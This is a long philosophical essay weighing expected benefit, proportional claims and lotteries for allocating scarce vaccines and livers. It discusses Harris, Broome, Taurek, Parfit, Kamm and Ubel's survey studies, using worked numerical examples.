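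Utilitarians can reply that adding up benefits doesn't mean forgetting that people are separate. A surgeon who saves 70 patients instead of 50 need not believe that the extra survivors make up for anyone's death. Nothing does, but the 20 additional people who would have died under equal shares are separate people too, and nothing would have made up for their deaths either. Someone who refuses to add has to explain why those 20 deaths shouldn't affect the decision. The reply works well when everyone has the same thing at stake, as the liver patients do. It does less to explain why 21 ankles should outweigh a life.

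Suppose that, in the vaccine example, high-risk people need ten times the usual dose. The 10,000 doses could then protect 1,000 of them and prevent 50 deaths, or protect all 10,000 low-risk people and prevent 100. Greatest expected benefit now favours the low-risk group. Kamm describes a view of fairness on which we should compare people one at a time, by the risk each faces when we allocate. She applies it to a choice between treating people who already have AIDS and preventing a larger number of future deaths. On this view the high-risk people should get the doses, because each of them is in more danger than any low-risk person and has more to gain. Fifty more people would die as a result, and the small risk each low-risk person faced beforehand would not make their deaths any less bad.

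### Saving the most lives

Many people who aren't utilitarians still believe that we should save as many lives as we can. Harris is one of them, although his 1987 article is an attack on quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, a unit that values a year in full health at 1, a year in poorer health at less, and death at 0. "Each life counts for one and that is why more count for more," he wrote. To save fewer people than we could is, in his view, to value the lives of the others at zero. (Savulescu attributes to Harris the view that the rescuer should toss a coin between one sailor and five, as the philosopher John Taurek had argued. That doesn't fit the 1987 article.)

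Kamm describes another way to reach the same conclusion. One person's need balances another's equal need, so the larger of two groups has people left over whose need nothing balances. One can accept this argument without adding up amounts of well-being.

Savulescu compares people's chances as well as counting them. He argues that if we should save the greatest number, ventilators should go to the patients whose chances improve most and who need the machine for the shortest time. The part about time is easy to accept. If one patient needs a ventilator for six weeks and others need it for two weeks each, the choice is between saving one person and saving three. The part about chances is harder to accept, because when a surgeon gives a liver to a patient with a 70% chance instead of one with a 30% chance, there is one person on each side, and each will die without it. Favoring the higher chance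 saves more people only when we add up the chances over many livers. So people who rely on balancing can agree that the rescuer should save the five sailors and still doubt that the 70% group should get every liver. Harris's reason concerns the number of survivors, so it seems to cover both cases.

People who agree that everyone counts equally can also disagree about what to count. Harris imagines seven patients who will all die without treatment. Six would gain a year each, and the seventh, George, would gain seven years from an operation that costs as much as treating five of the others. A planner who maximises life-years treats George instead of those five, and Harris thinks this gives no value to the other patients' lives. In *Combatting Covid-19* (2020), he appeals to Bentham's dictum that everybody should count for one and nobody for more than one. Chappell replies in *Against “Saving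 Lives”* that equal concern means giving equal weight to equal interests, and that people don't all have an equal interest in life-saving treatment.

The choice between saving lives and saving life-years may matter less in practice than it does to George. *Investigating Ethical Tradeoffs in Crisis Standards of Care* simulated several rules for allocating ventilators and found that the rules that saved more lives on average also saved more life-years.

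Rhodes, in *Pandemic Justice*, argues for using prognosis without maximising anything as precise as life-years. On her account, triage doctors exclude the few patients least likely to survive and treat the rest, starting with the most urgent, without ranking everybody. She sees no reason to prefer a patient who will live twelve months to one who will live eleven. But she overstates the contrast with utilitarianism when she suggests that utilitarians would have ranked people by life expectancy in the 2004 flu vaccine shortage and passed over the elderly. A utilitarian would also multiply each person's remaining years by how much the vaccine cuts their risk, which can favour either the old or the young.

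### Unlucky twice

Harris's best-known objection to QALYs concerns people who are already badly off. Suppose two people need the same life-saving treatment and would live equally long after it, but a past accident has left one of them paraplegic. A year with paraplegia scores less than a year in full health, so a planner who maximises QALYs will save the other person. Harris calls this double jeopardy, because the accident first disables the victim and then counts against saving them. He also objects to choosing between people by life expectancy, and Williams took him to reject choosing by prognosis as well.

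In *Double jeopardy and the use of QALYs in health care allocation*, Singer, McKie and colleagues (1995) aim to identify what is sound in the double jeopardy objection and to answer it. Pomona College's notes summarise their case. When a treatment improves quality of life, QALYs usually favour people in poor health, because they have more room to improve. When a treatment saves lives, QALYs can count against them. But Singer and colleagues argue that self-interested people behind a veil of ignorance would still choose the QALY rule, because they would want to save those with the strongest interest in continuing to live.

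According to the notes, this argument is incomplete, because people behind the veil don't know that they will be the ones with the most to gain. In the notes' example, Otto would live for 20 years with a new heart and Richard for 38, and you are equally likely to be either of them. You can expect 19 years if Richard always gets the heart, but 14.5 if they toss a coin.

Harris replied in the same year. According to Pomona College's notes, he argued that everyone has an equal interest in continuing to live, and that a rule isn't just merely because people behind a veil of ignorance would choose it, since they might choose something unjust, such as slavery. Singer's side defended both the QALY and the veil in a rejoinder, *Double jeopardy, the equal value of lives and the veil of ignorance*.

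The dispute is easier to settle if we separate quality of life from the chance of survival. If the paraplegic patient and the other patient are equally likely to survive, choosing between them by quality of life saves no additional lives and only means that the survivors are in better health. Choosing by prognosis does save more lives, 20 more than equal shares in the transplant example. Harris believes both that we should save as many people as possible and that we should show no preference between patients. These beliefs conflict in the transplant example but not in the case of the paraplegic patient, so his objection is much stronger in the second case.

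The law has sometimes made a similar distinction. In 1995 the Court of Appeal in England ruled against the father of Jaymee Bowen, a child with leukaemia whom the health service had refused a second bone marrow transplant because it was expensive and unlikely to succeed. In the United States, Oregon's attempts to use QALYs failed on antidiscrimination grounds, according to *Bubbles under the wallpaper*.

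Harris admitted that he had no satisfactory principle for choosing between patients. He preferred to question the premise that helping one person means failing another. Before a health service lets anyone die, he argued, the country should check whether everything else in the national budget, including defence, matters more than saving them. This is a fair challenge to a fixed health budget, but more money can't provide enough livers, or enough vaccine in time.

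### Disability

Singer has defended using quality of life to choose whose life to save. He argues that if disability makes life less good, we do more good by saving someone without a disability, and if it doesn't, we have no reason to prevent or cure disabilities.

Kamm thinks we can avoid both conclusions, because a fact can be a reason in one decision and irrelevant in another. A paralysed finger makes life a little worse, so we have a reason to cure it. But if two people have pneumonia and we can save only one, it should make no difference that one of them has a missing finger. Her question is what an impartial distributor should do, so she doesn't rely on the idea that disabled people needn't give way to others. A person may keep medicine that will save their own leg even if it would save both of someone else's, but a public official with one dose should give it to the person who would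 otherwise lose both legs.

Kamm also thinks that disability is sometimes relevant. If a disabled patient would live for two years after surgery and a nondisabled patient for 20, she thinks it may be fair to choose the second, even though the disability causes the difference. She also imagines two paraplegic patients with fatal heart disease. The heart medicine would cure one patient's paraplegia as well, so it might be right to save that patient. It wouldn't follow that we should choose a patient who was never paralysed over one who is, because the medicine doesn't cause that difference in mobility.

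This suggests a limit on expected benefit that many people would accept: a large difference in what the treatment does can decide who gets it, but a small difference, or one that existed before treatment, can't. The liver patients fall somewhere in between, because the difference between a 70% and a 30% chance that the transplant works is large but may come from other illnesses they already had.

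Expected benefit doesn't justify every case in which doctors have refused treatment because of a disability. Savulescu cites a 2024 study of major American centres which found that only 26 children with Down syndrome had been candidates for a heart transplant between 1992 and 2020, and that they did about as well as other children. If their chances are the same, a planner who wants the most survivors has no reason to give them lower priority.

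### When injustice caused the prognosis

The critics also object to allocating by expected benefit when society is to blame for a patient's poor chances. *Operative public values as a tool for healthcare decisions* argues that a patient's likelihood of surviving intensive care reflects class and ethnicity, because poorer people and members of some minorities have had less access to healthy food and medical care all their lives. Doctors who choose the patients most likely to survive can therefore perpetuate inequality without intending to. *Frailty Triage* raises the same concern about scoring older patients by frailty, since studies suggest that frailty is more common among people of low socio-economic status.

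Official guidance tends to include both justice and survival as goals. *The role of social justice in triage revisited* describes the Council of Europe's 2023 recommendations for shortages, which call for attention to systematically disadvantaged groups and for priority to minimising deaths and illness. For vaccines, these aims usually favour the same groups, since disadvantage tends to raise baseline risk. Zohny and colleagues note that, for ventilators, a heavier burden of illness can be a reason for both higher and lower priority.

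*Simulation of the mortality after different ex ante (secondary) and ex post (tertiary) triage methods* modelled a survival rule under which doctors keep reassessing patients and can move a bed from one who is unlikely to survive to one with better chances. Deaths in intensive care fell in every group of patients, including disabled people and those with existing illnesses. A law that forbade such moves led to more deaths among disabled people than among others.

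A rule can help a disadvantaged group and still widen the gap between that group and others. Suppose 100 disadvantaged patients and 100 others need 100 beds, and everyone without a bed will die. Among the disadvantaged, 40 have a 70% chance of surviving in a bed and 60 have a 30% chance. Among the others, 60 have a 70% chance and 40 have a 30% chance. With a lottery, 23 disadvantaged patients and 27 others survive on average. If doctors give the beds to everyone with a 70% chance, the averages are 28 and 42. Five more disadvantaged patients survive, but the difference between the groups grows from 4 survivors to 14.

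Whether the second rule "compounds" the injustice depends on whether we care more about the five people or about the difference. The transplant example offers no such consolation, because everyone in the 30% group has the same poor prognosis, and the group goes from 15 survivors under equal shares to none.

The ignorance argument gives no weight to injustice, because a 30% chance counts the same whether bad luck or a dangerous workplace caused it. *COVID-19 double jeopardy* proposes veil-of-ignorance reasoning for societies that start out unjust, but a person who cares only about surviving would still choose the rule that gives them a 35% chance. To give the injustice weight, we have to drop the assumption that only the size of the benefit matters. Even then, we would need to explain why patients who may have done nothing to cause the injustice should give up livers to correct it. Defenders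 of expected benefit can add that the unfairness is in the world and not in the policy, though this reply is less convincing when the people who set the policy also ran the workplace.

### What the argument supports in the two examples

In the vaccine example, the argument supports giving all 10,000 doses to the high-risk group, which prevents 500 deaths. Most of its critics would agree with this allocation. High-risk people are in more danger and, as long as a dose works about as well in both groups, each of them gains more from it, so comparing people one at a time gives the same answer as adding up benefits across people. Harris also wanted Covid-19 vaccines to go to the most vulnerable until there was enough for everyone.

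In the transplant example, the argument supports giving all 100 livers to the 70% group, which saves 70 people, 20 more than equal shares. This conclusion depends on adding up benefits across patients and on assuming that the other patients have no claim to a chance of their own. The recommendation doesn't weaken as the difference in prognosis shrinks. If the two groups had a 51% and a 49% chance, the first group should still get every liver under this argument. That would save one more life on average than equal shares, but it would leave 100 people with no chance.

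## The case for equal shares or equal chances

A patient with a 49% chance of survival who is denied any chance of a liver because others have a 51% chance could reasonably complain that this is unfair. The philosopher John Broome has the best-known theory of such complaints. Some reasons for giving a person a good are duties owed to that person, and Broome calls these claims. A patient's need for a liver can be the source of a claim. If the patient is also a surgeon who would save other people, that is another reason to give the patient the liver, but it isn't a duty owed to the patient. On Broome's theory, fairness means satisfying claims in proportion to their strength.

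Piller's *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes Broome as saying that "proportion" needn't be very precise, as long as equal claims get equal satisfaction, stronger claims get more than weaker ones, and weaker claims get something. Fairness in this sense depends only on how well the surgeons satisfy one patient's claim compared with another's, so someone who gets very little has no complaint of unfairness if everyone with an equal claim gets equally little.

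Sharadin (2016), in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents’ Claims*, puts the rule as a formula. If G is the number of units to divide and S is the strength of a person's claim, then

person's share = G × (S ÷ the sum of everyone's S).

Suppose that in the vaccine example the strength of a claim is proportional to baseline risk, so that each high-risk person has a claim of strength 5 and each low-risk person a claim of strength 1. The strengths add up to 60,000, so the formula gives each high-risk person five-sixths of a dose and each low-risk person one-sixth. The high-risk group gets about 8,333 doses and the low-risk group about 1,667, the same split as under Aristotle's proportional equality. This prevents about 433 deaths, compared with 300 under equal shares and a maximum of 500.

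Broome's theory gives equal shares only when claims are equal. Someone who wants each group to get 5,000 doses has to argue that a person with a 10% risk of dying has no stronger claim to a dose than a person with a 2% risk. One way to argue this is to change what people are said to have a claim to. In Piller's example, young patients have stronger claims to scarce treatment than old ones if people have a claim to a reasonably long life, but age makes no difference if ill people simply have a claim to medical attention. Similarly, someone could hold that every resident has a claim to an equal part of whatever the health authority hands out. This is a natural view of a cash payment, but it is harder to defend for a vaccine, which nobody would want if there were no danger.

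### Does a poor prognosis weaken a claim?

All 200 liver patients will die without a transplant. If claims depend on baseline risk, they are therefore equal, and everyone should have the same chance of a liver. If claims are proportional to expected benefit, each patient in the 70% group has a claim 7/3 as strong as a patient in the 30% group. The groups then get 70 and 30 livers, and 58 patients survive on average (49 and 9).

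| Strength of a claim | Doses, high-risk / low-risk | Deaths prevented | Livers, 70% group / 30% group | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same for everyone | 5,000 / 5,000 | 300 | 50 / 50 | 50 |
| Follows baseline risk | 8,333 / 1,667 | 433 | 50 / 50 | 50 |
| Follows expected benefit | 8,333 / 1,667 | 433 | 70 / 30 | 58 |

Allocating the vaccine by baseline risk leads to the same result as allocating it by expected benefit only because a dose halves everyone's risk. For the livers, the two methods differ by eight lives saved.

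Fumagalli (2021), in *We Should Not Use Randomization Procedures to Allocate Scarce Life-Saving Resources*, treats both medical need and likelihood of benefit as affecting the strength of a person's claim. He adds that this doesn't rank people's lives, since two lives can be equally worthy even when one person has a stronger claim to a particular treatment. In the extreme case, a patient who would certainly die even with a transplant has no claim to a liver, however urgent their condition, so prognosis must matter at least sometimes.

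A difference in benefit might matter only above some threshold, though. Piller notes that we don't usually think every such difference affects a claim, since a cheerful person has no stronger claim to treatment than a gloomy one. Wu (2022), in *Fairness as comparative desert*, imagines two patients of the same age who need the same kidney, one of whom would live three days longer with it than the other. Wu thinks the three days are morally irrelevant and that it would be unfair to give the patient who would gain less no chance. But if a patient in their late eighties would gain a month and one in their early twenties would gain 19 years, Wu thinks the younger one should simply get the kidney.

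The liver patients are between these cases. A patient in the 70% group who is refused a liver loses more than twice as large a chance of living as a patient in the 30% group, and it seems hard to deny that this affects the strength of their claims. But a patient who would lose a 30% chance of surviving still has a claim, because a great deal is at stake. Even if claims are proportional to expected benefit, Broome's rule gives that patient's group 30 livers, while a utilitarian would give it none.

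Broome's theory can't settle this question by itself. Tomlin (2012), in *On Fairness and Claims*, argues that if fairness is the proportional satisfaction of claims, it can't help us decide what claims people have. Tomlin takes this as a reason to doubt that claims are the right starting point for a theory of fairness. At the least, the surgeons have to decide whether prognosis matters before they can use the theory.

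### Lotteries

Giving someone five-sixths of a dose would be no use. For goods that can't be divided, Broome replaces shares with a weighted lottery, in which a person's chance of winning is proportional to the strength of their claim. In the vaccine example, a high-risk person would have an 83% chance of a dose and a low-risk person a 17% chance. With 20,000 people in the draw, each group would get almost exactly the number of doses that the formula gives it.

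Broome argues that a lottery is only partly fair, since it ends with some people having the good and others having nothing. If two patients with equal claims need one liver, the outcome is unequal whichever of them gets it, but tossing a coin at least treats them equally beforehand. The only perfectly fair thing would be to give the liver to neither. Piller argues that several of Broome's critics misread him as saying that a chance of a liver is a kind of substitute for a liver, and so object that the loser of a coin toss has received nothing. On Piller's reading, Broome can agree that the loser has received nothing and still has an unsatisfied claim, because Broome is calling the surgeon's treatment of the patients partly fair.

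Broome regards this explanation of why lotteries are worth holding as the main argument for his theory. The theory accounts for Diamond's preference for tossing a coin, which Harsanyi's axioms rule out. In *Selecting people randomly* (1984), Broome argues that utilitarian reasoning can't adequately explain when fairness requires random selection.

The philosopher Brad Hooker finds weighted lotteries highly implausible. Suppose you need a medicine to save your life and somebody else needs it to save a little finger. If a life is a thousand times as important as a finger, a weighted lottery gives the other person about one chance in a thousand of getting the medicine while you die. Hooker sees no reason to take that risk, since giving you the medicine seems completely fair.

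Piller replies that Broome's theory doesn't recommend a lottery here. Skipping the lottery is unfair because it denies the person with the weaker claim a chance they should have had, but holding it risks the unfairness of that person winning. If the claims are in the ratio 51 to 49, skipping the lottery denies someone a 49% chance, and it would be only slightly unfair if the person with the weaker claim won. If the ratio is 90 to 10, skipping the lottery denies someone only a 10% chance, and it would be very unfair if the person with the weaker claim won. Piller concludes that weighted lotteries are the fairest choice only when claims are of similar strength.

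In the vaccine example, the claims are in the ratio 83 to 17, which is nearer to Piller's second case than to his first. Fairness itself may therefore favor giving the high-risk group all 10,000 doses, as a utilitarian would. The liver example is harder to judge, because claims in the ratio 70 to 30 are neither close nor far apart.

Lazenby (2014), in *Broome on Fairness and Lotteries*, argues that the fairness of a lottery should count only as a tie-breaker between equally fair outcomes. On this view the stronger claim should win even at 51 to 49. Broome had already objected that if two equally needy people should each have a 50% chance, it is implausible that one of them should have no chance at all as soon as he becomes minutely less needy. If a lottery's fairness matters, a tiny difference between claims shouldn't outweigh it.

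Bourguignon and Mossé's *How to count sore throats* (2025) gives another reason for lotteries between people with nearly equal claims. In a case of Kamm's, you can either save one person's life or save another person's life and also cure a third person's sore throat. Many people think you should toss a coin. Bourguignon and Mossé's explanation is that using the sore throat as a tie-breaker would deprive the first person of a fair 50% chance of living, which no number of sore throats can outweigh. They also show that this explanation creates new problem cases for theories of when small benefits add up. It doesn't clearly protect the patient with a 49% chance, because the competing benefit there is a slightly better chance of life, not a cured sore throat.

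Lotteries that extend over time raise further problems. Le Blevennec (2023), in *Fairness and Chance in Diachronic Lotteries*, responds to the philosopher Gerard Vong's charge that lotteries of Broome's kind are unfair in such cases. One problem is that a series of draws that each look proportional can produce a disproportionate result. Suppose livers arrive one at a time, and for each one the surgeons hold a new draw in which every waiting patient from the 70% group has seven tickets and every waiting patient from the 30% group has three. Winners leave the pool, so the 70% group shrinks faster and its share of the tickets falls. After 100 livers it will have received about 64, not 70.

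### Do the numbers count?

Broome weighs fairness against the number of lives saved. Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, argued that the number of lives is not in itself something to weigh. Suppose David needs your whole supply of a drug to survive, and five other people need a fifth of it each. Taurek suggested tossing a coin so that all six have the same chance, whereas most people think you should save the five.

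In one of Taurek's arguments, the drug belongs to David. Taurek thought that David may keep it, and that the five would be murderers if they took it by force. If told that five deaths are worse than one, David could ask, "Worse for whom?" His own death is worse for him, and each of the other deaths is worse for the person who dies, but nobody suffers all five deaths. And if David may use his drug to save himself, Taurek saw no reason why you may not use yours to save David if he is your friend.

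Parfit (1978) replied in *Innumerate Ethics* that David's permission is a permission to save himself. Most of us think that people may give some priority to their own lives, and perhaps to those of people they love, because they shouldn't have to bear too great a loss for strangers. It doesn't follow that someone who would lose nothing either way may let the five die. Surgeons and health authorities are normally in that position. Taurek himself thought that officials have less freedom than private people. An army doctor treating five soldiers with the army's drug may not give it to a foreign friend instead.

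Taurek also rejected adding up different people's losses. Parfit asked what was wrong with doing so. You would suffer more from fifty headaches than from one, although you would never feel all fifty at once. If fifty people have one headache each, there is about as much suffering as if you had all fifty, and again nobody feels the total. Someone who thinks a total counts only if one person feels it should explain why that person needn't feel it all at one moment.

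Parfit accepted that there are limits to adding up different people's harms. He thought we might have to prevent one person's agony before any number of much smaller pains, because the urgency of people's claims needn't match the badness of the outcome. But that is a reason not to add up small harms against a large one, and it doesn't apply when all six people stand to lose their lives.

Taurek charged that saving the larger number fails to show equal concern for each person. Parfit answered, "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." Harris used nearly the same words nine years later. But a coin toss between David and the five also counts each of the six people equally, by giving them the same chance. Getting from equal weight to saving the five requires assuming that equal weights add up, which Taurek denied.

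An egalitarian can reach the same conclusion without adding up benefits across people. If you save the five, each of them gets a fifth of the good you distribute and David gets nothing. If you save David, he gets all of it and the five get nothing. Saving the five is therefore much more equal on measures of inequality based on shares of the total. On other measures, such as variance, the two outcomes are equally unequal, so the argument depends on the measure.

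For public policy, Taurek's most interesting argument concerns a rescue service that all six people have paid for. If the service always saves the larger group, David has paid for a service that will leave him to die, and Taurek thought he should have a chance of rescue in return. The argument could also apply to low-risk people and patients with poor prognoses, who have usually paid their taxes too. Parfit replied that the argument would go too far. If the service could save either five lives or David's umbrella, nobody would toss a coin, even though David had paid. He suggested that the better solution is for the five to pay David's share.

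That works well for the vaccine example, where the low-risk group could get something else of value, but badly for a patient who will die without a liver. However, if everyone joined the rescue service before knowing who would be stranded with whom, each would have wanted the rule that saves the larger group, as Savulescu's sailors would. Taurek's argument is stronger for people who never had the chance to choose a rule before knowing their risk, such as someone born with an illness that makes transplants likely to fail.

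Parfit admitted that tossing a coin has some merit, because it gives David a chance, but he thought the lives of the five outweigh this. Broome (1998), in *Kamm on fairness*, reaches almost the same conclusion. He argues that tossing a coin is the only fair way to choose between one person and five, but that you should save the five anyway because the greater good overrides fairness. Lawlor, in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, defends a middle position that numbers matter but we don't always have to save the greater number.

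Broome's view about the five doesn't settle what to do with the livers. Tossing a coin between one person and five saves three people on average, two-fifths fewer than the rescuer could save. An equal lottery for the livers saves 50 people instead of 70, or two-sevenths fewer. The lottery loses a smaller share of the lives that could be saved, and it gives a chance to 100 people who would otherwise have none, while the coin toss does this only for David. Someone who agrees with Broome about the rescue could therefore consistently favour some kind of lottery for the livers.

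### Measuring the strength of claims

James Kirkpatrick and Nick Eastwood object that it is nearly impossible to work out the right weights for a weighted lottery. In their cases, as Sharadin sets them out, Ann needs a medicine to save her life and Bryant needs it to save a finger. Ann's claim is stronger, but nobody can say how many times stronger. If Charles needs it to save an arm, his chance should be better than Bryant's, but nobody can say by how much. Kirkpatrick and Eastwood conclude that, since fairness can't require the impossible, it doesn't require claims to be satisfied in proportion to their strength.

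Sharadin points out that if this objection works, it also works against dividing money or food by the strength of people's claims, which hardly anyone objects to. The formula also needs only the relative strengths of claims. If Ann and Amy both need the medicine to stay alive, they should have equal chances, and we don't have to know how strong their claims are on an absolute scale. Sharadin also argues that a theory of fairness doesn't have to include a method for measuring claims. If we don't know how strong the claims are, we can't follow the theory, but that isn't a flaw in the theory.

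Piller thinks claims are often easy to measure, for example when one person has done nine hours of a shared task and another has done one. When they aren't, a rough range may be all there is to know. He would put the claim of a person who stands to lose an arm at between 75% and 98%, against that of a person who stands to lose a finger. One could pick a number from that range at random and use it to weight a lottery, although Piller doesn't think a lottery is right in this case.

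The objection has little force in the two examples, where everyone has the same thing at stake and the numbers are given. It would be more serious for a health service that had to weigh a vaccine for some people against hip replacements for others. But utilitarians would have to make the same comparison, and so would anyone else who considers the size of people's needs.

### Levelling down

If the health authority throws away all 10,000 doses, it satisfies everyone's claim to the same extent, namely not at all. Broome's theory implies that this is perfectly fair, even though 1,200 people die.

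This is the levelling-down objection, and it also applies to egalitarians about outcomes, since the surgeons could make survival equal by transplanting no livers. Broome replies that fairness is only one value among several. He thinks that claims should be satisfied, and in proportion to their strength, but that only the second requirement is a matter of fairness. Destroying the doses would be fair but clearly wrong. *Fairness versus doing the most good* (Broome, 1994) analyses the rationing of medicine as a conflict between these two aims, using Oregon's plan as an example.

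Critics might add that the egalitarian can't just admit that destroying the doses is wrong overall, because destroying them doesn't seem better in any respect. Nobody gains from it. Broome has an answer, which Tomlin quotes from Broome's book *Weighing Goods*. He argues that unfairness harms the person whose claim gets less than its proportional share. If nobody gets a liver, nobody suffers that harm.

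This is more convincing in some cases than in others. Piller describes children who would rather have no family outing than see a sibling get their way, and two rival states that would prefer a prestigious project to go to neither of them. In these cases, people really do lose something when a rival gets ahead. Dying patients aren't rivals in this way, and it would be strange to tell one of them that things were better in one respect because the other patients were dying as well. So the egalitarian's reply works, but at a price. If the surgeons should never waste a liver for the sake of fairness, then the fairness of everyone having nothing has very little weight in that decision, and it is natural to ask why equal chances should have more. (People who give priority to the worse off don't have this problem, since they never count a loss to one person as a gain in itself.)

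A better answer may be to deny that fairness is purely relative. *How to be absolutely fair Part I* (Wintein and Heilmann 2024) gives an example in which Romeo owes Abram 20 and Benvolio 60 but has only 40. It seems fair to pay them 10 and 30, half of what he owes each of them. On Broome's theory it is just as fair to pay them 5 and 15 and keep the rest. Wintein and Heilmann list several philosophers, including Hooker and Vong, who think fairness requires more than proportionality, and offer the first full theory of how the absolute and relative parts of fairness fit together. On their view, fairness requires satisfying people's claims as far as possible, without giving anyone more than they have a claim to, and in proportion to the strength of those claims. When these requirements conflict, satisfying claims comes first, because "fairness should not demand to level down".

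The vaccine example shows the difference if there are 15,000 doses. At a ratio of five to one, the formula gives each high-risk person 1.25 doses, but nobody needs more than one. If the authority gives every high-risk person one dose and keeps to five to one, each low-risk person can have only a 20% chance of a dose, which uses 2,000 doses. The remaining 3,000 would go to waste, although they would prevent 30 deaths if used. Broome would say that the authority should use them even though this is less fair. Wintein and Heilmann would say that fairness requires using them. They would give each high-risk person one dose and hold a lottery among the low-risk people for the other 5,000.

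Both sides would therefore hand out every dose. They disagree about whether a person has been treated unfairly when everybody gets too little, and ordinary language doesn't clearly support either side. Piller imagines a teacher who marks every essay by throwing dice. The students have a complaint, but Piller thinks it is about injustice or disrespect rather than unfairness, since they were all treated the same way. Wu defends Broome with a similar example, in which two equally skilled basket weavers trade their baskets for half the usual amount of grain after a poor harvest. Both get less than they deserve, but neither seems to have been treated unfairly compared with the other.

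Wintein and Heilmann's version is better for defending equal shares in practice, because it doesn't imply that throwing medicine away is the fairest policy. But it doesn't support equal shares any more strongly when claims are unequal, and neither version can justify splitting the vaccine 5,000 to 5,000 between groups whose risks are 10% and 2%.

### Practical reasons for a uniform rule

Some reasons for equal shares or equal chances have little to do with claims. A uniform rule is simple and hard to manipulate. It may also keep the public's trust, avoid stigmatising anyone, and express the idea that everyone belongs to the community on the same terms. Officials also may not know who is at high risk. A utilitarian can accept any of these reasons insofar as they affect how many people live, and we can use the examples to check how large the effects would have to be to justify a uniform rule.

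Giving doses to the high-risk group prevents 5 deaths per 100 doses, while equal shares prevent 3. If the authority wastes some doses while it works out who qualifies, targeting still prevents more deaths unless it wastes at least 40% of them. Targeting also prevents more deaths as long as low-risk people get fewer than half the doses. They might get doses by lying about their health, or because high-risk people stay away to keep their neighbours from learning that they belong to the group. In this example, stigma and cheating would have to be extreme to justify equal shares.

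Similarly, if the public thought it unfair to give every liver to the 70% group and some people stopped donating, the policy would still save more lives than a lottery unless donations fell by more than two-sevenths, or about 29%. But if the two groups had chances of 51% and 49%, losing 2% of the livers would cancel the advantage of choosing by prognosis. So a utilitarian has good practical reasons to hold a lottery when the difference between patients is small. This answers the complaint of the patient with a 49% chance, but because a lottery may save more lives, not because it is fairer.

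Simplicity is a weaker reason for using a lottery than it seems. Fumagalli notes that a weighted lottery needs more information than giving the resource directly to the people with the strongest claims, because the organisers must know how much the claims differ, not just which are stronger. An unweighted lottery needs very little information, but only because it ignores differences that may affect who survives. In the first wave of Covid-19, doctors could usually rank patients by need and other clinical factors despite having little time. A lottery also doesn't relieve doctors of responsibility, since they are responsible for choosing to hold one.

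A better reason for using lotteries is that they resist manipulation. Saunders, in *The Equality of Lotteries*, discusses the allocation of school places by lottery in Brighton and Hove. He argues that when people have equal claims, a lottery is better than an auction because it excludes unjust influences, such as parents' wealth. Al Hashmi, in *Lotteries and Immigration*, examines the related argument that lotteries keep bad reasons and biases out of the selection of immigrants, and concludes that they are not ideal for this purpose. Fumagalli's discussion makes one limit clear: officials usually decide who may enter a lottery before holding it, and prejudice can affect that decision as easily as the final one.

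Lotteries do no harm when there is no relevant difference between people. If the health authority had only 5,000 doses and gave them all to the high-risk group, half of that group would still go without, and a utilitarian wouldn't mind which half. A draw would cause no extra deaths and would stop the director from favouring friends. Fumagalli objects that exact ties are very rare among real patients. This is true, but the ties that matter in practice are between people whom doctors can't reliably tell apart, and he accepts that some of these exist.

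Shared membership is the reason for equal shares that a utilitarian is least able to accept on its own terms. Citizens get one vote each, even though some have much more at stake in an election than others, and equal shares of a scarce medicine could express the same equal standing. A utilitarian would value this if it made people more willing to cooperate. Someone who thinks equal standing matters in itself would keep equal shares even if they changed no one's behaviour.

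But equal standing doesn't obviously require equal amounts. An ambulance service treats people as equals even though it goes only to those who need it. The high-risk group's priority for the vaccine is similar, because a low-risk person would get the same priority if their own risk rose to 10%. It is harder to justify greatest expected benefit in this way to the patients in the 30% group, who will never get a liver, however long they wait, unless the supply increases or their prognosis improves.

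## What people choose when uniformity costs lives

Some people may value equal treatment enough to accept extra deaths for it. In *Cost-effectiveness analysis in a setting of budget constraints*, Ubel, DeKay and colleagues (1996) asked people to choose between two ways of screening a low-risk population for colon cancer on a fixed budget. A cheap test offered to everyone would save 1,000 lives, while a better test offered to half the population would save 1,100. The cheap test was recommended by 56% of prospective jurors, 53% of medical ethicists and 41% of experts in medical decision making, the kind of people who carry out cost-effectiveness analyses. Most people who chose it gave equity as their reason. A smaller number said that offering a test to only half the population wasn't politically feasible, or that 100 extra lives were too few to justify it.

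Everyone in this population has the same risk, so nobody can claim a test on the grounds of greater need. In the vaccine example, dividing the vaccine equally means disregarding the high-risk group's greater danger. Here there is no such difference to disregard, so the only drawback of treating everyone the same is the loss of 100 lives.

It is less obvious what the majority gained by giving up those lives. *Outside the operating room*, Ubel's later account of the study, specifies that the half who get the better test are chosen at random, so everyone has an equal chance of getting it. Suppose the population is a million people. The cheap test lowers each person's risk of dying by 0.1 percentage points. The better test lowers it by 0.22 points, so a person with an even chance of getting it gains 0.11 points on average. Everyone therefore has equal prospects under either plan, and better prospects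 with the draw. Broome's theory gives the majority some support, since the cheap test gives the same thing to everyone with an equal claim, while a draw leaves half of them with nothing. But someone who relies on this still has to think that the unfairness is worse than 100 deaths.

Practising doctors seem to favour uniformity about as often as the jurors did. When researchers put a similar choice to 881 medical students, residents and practising physicians at three Boston-area institutions, 36% of the students, 44% of the residents and 53% of the physicians chose the less effective test for everyone. Women chose it more often than men in all three groups. These figures don't show whether practising medicine makes people more egalitarian or whether the older doctors always were. More than half of the people contacted didn't reply.

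### When neither test reaches everyone

In a follow-up published in 2000, Ubel and his colleagues repeated the question with a new sample, and 56% again chose the cheap test. They also gave other people, selected at random, versions in which neither test could reach the whole population but the tests still saved 1,000 and 1,100 lives.

| Cheap test reaches | Better test reaches | Chose the cheap test |
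|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 56% |
| 90% | 40% | 27% |
| 50% | 25% | 28% |
| 50%, after answering the 100% version | 25% | 60% |

If people cared about equality as a matter of degree, the fall from 56% to 27% would be hard to explain. Pick two people at random from the population in the 90% version. The chance that only one of them gets tested is 18% with the cheap test and 48% with the better one, so the cheap test still treats people much more equally. Yet it has lost half its support. (In the 50% version, the same calculation gives 50% for the cheap test and 37.5% for the better one, so an egalitarian who measures equality in this way could consistently change sides.)

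The answers in the first three rows fit a different rule, that nobody should be left out. When the health service cannot cover everyone, it cannot follow this rule, and people go back to choosing the option that saves the most lives. This position is coherent and close to the idea that a public service belongs to every citizen, but it does not support uniformity that falls short of universal coverage.

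But the last row doesn't fit that rule either. Ubel's team first asked the original question, and 60% chose the cheap test. They then told the same people that twice as many patients qualified, so the cheap test would reach only 50% of them and the other test 25%. Almost nobody changed their mind. Perhaps they wanted to seem consistent, or still thought of the cheap test as the one for everybody. About a third of people would apparently answer the same question differently depending on what they had been asked just before.

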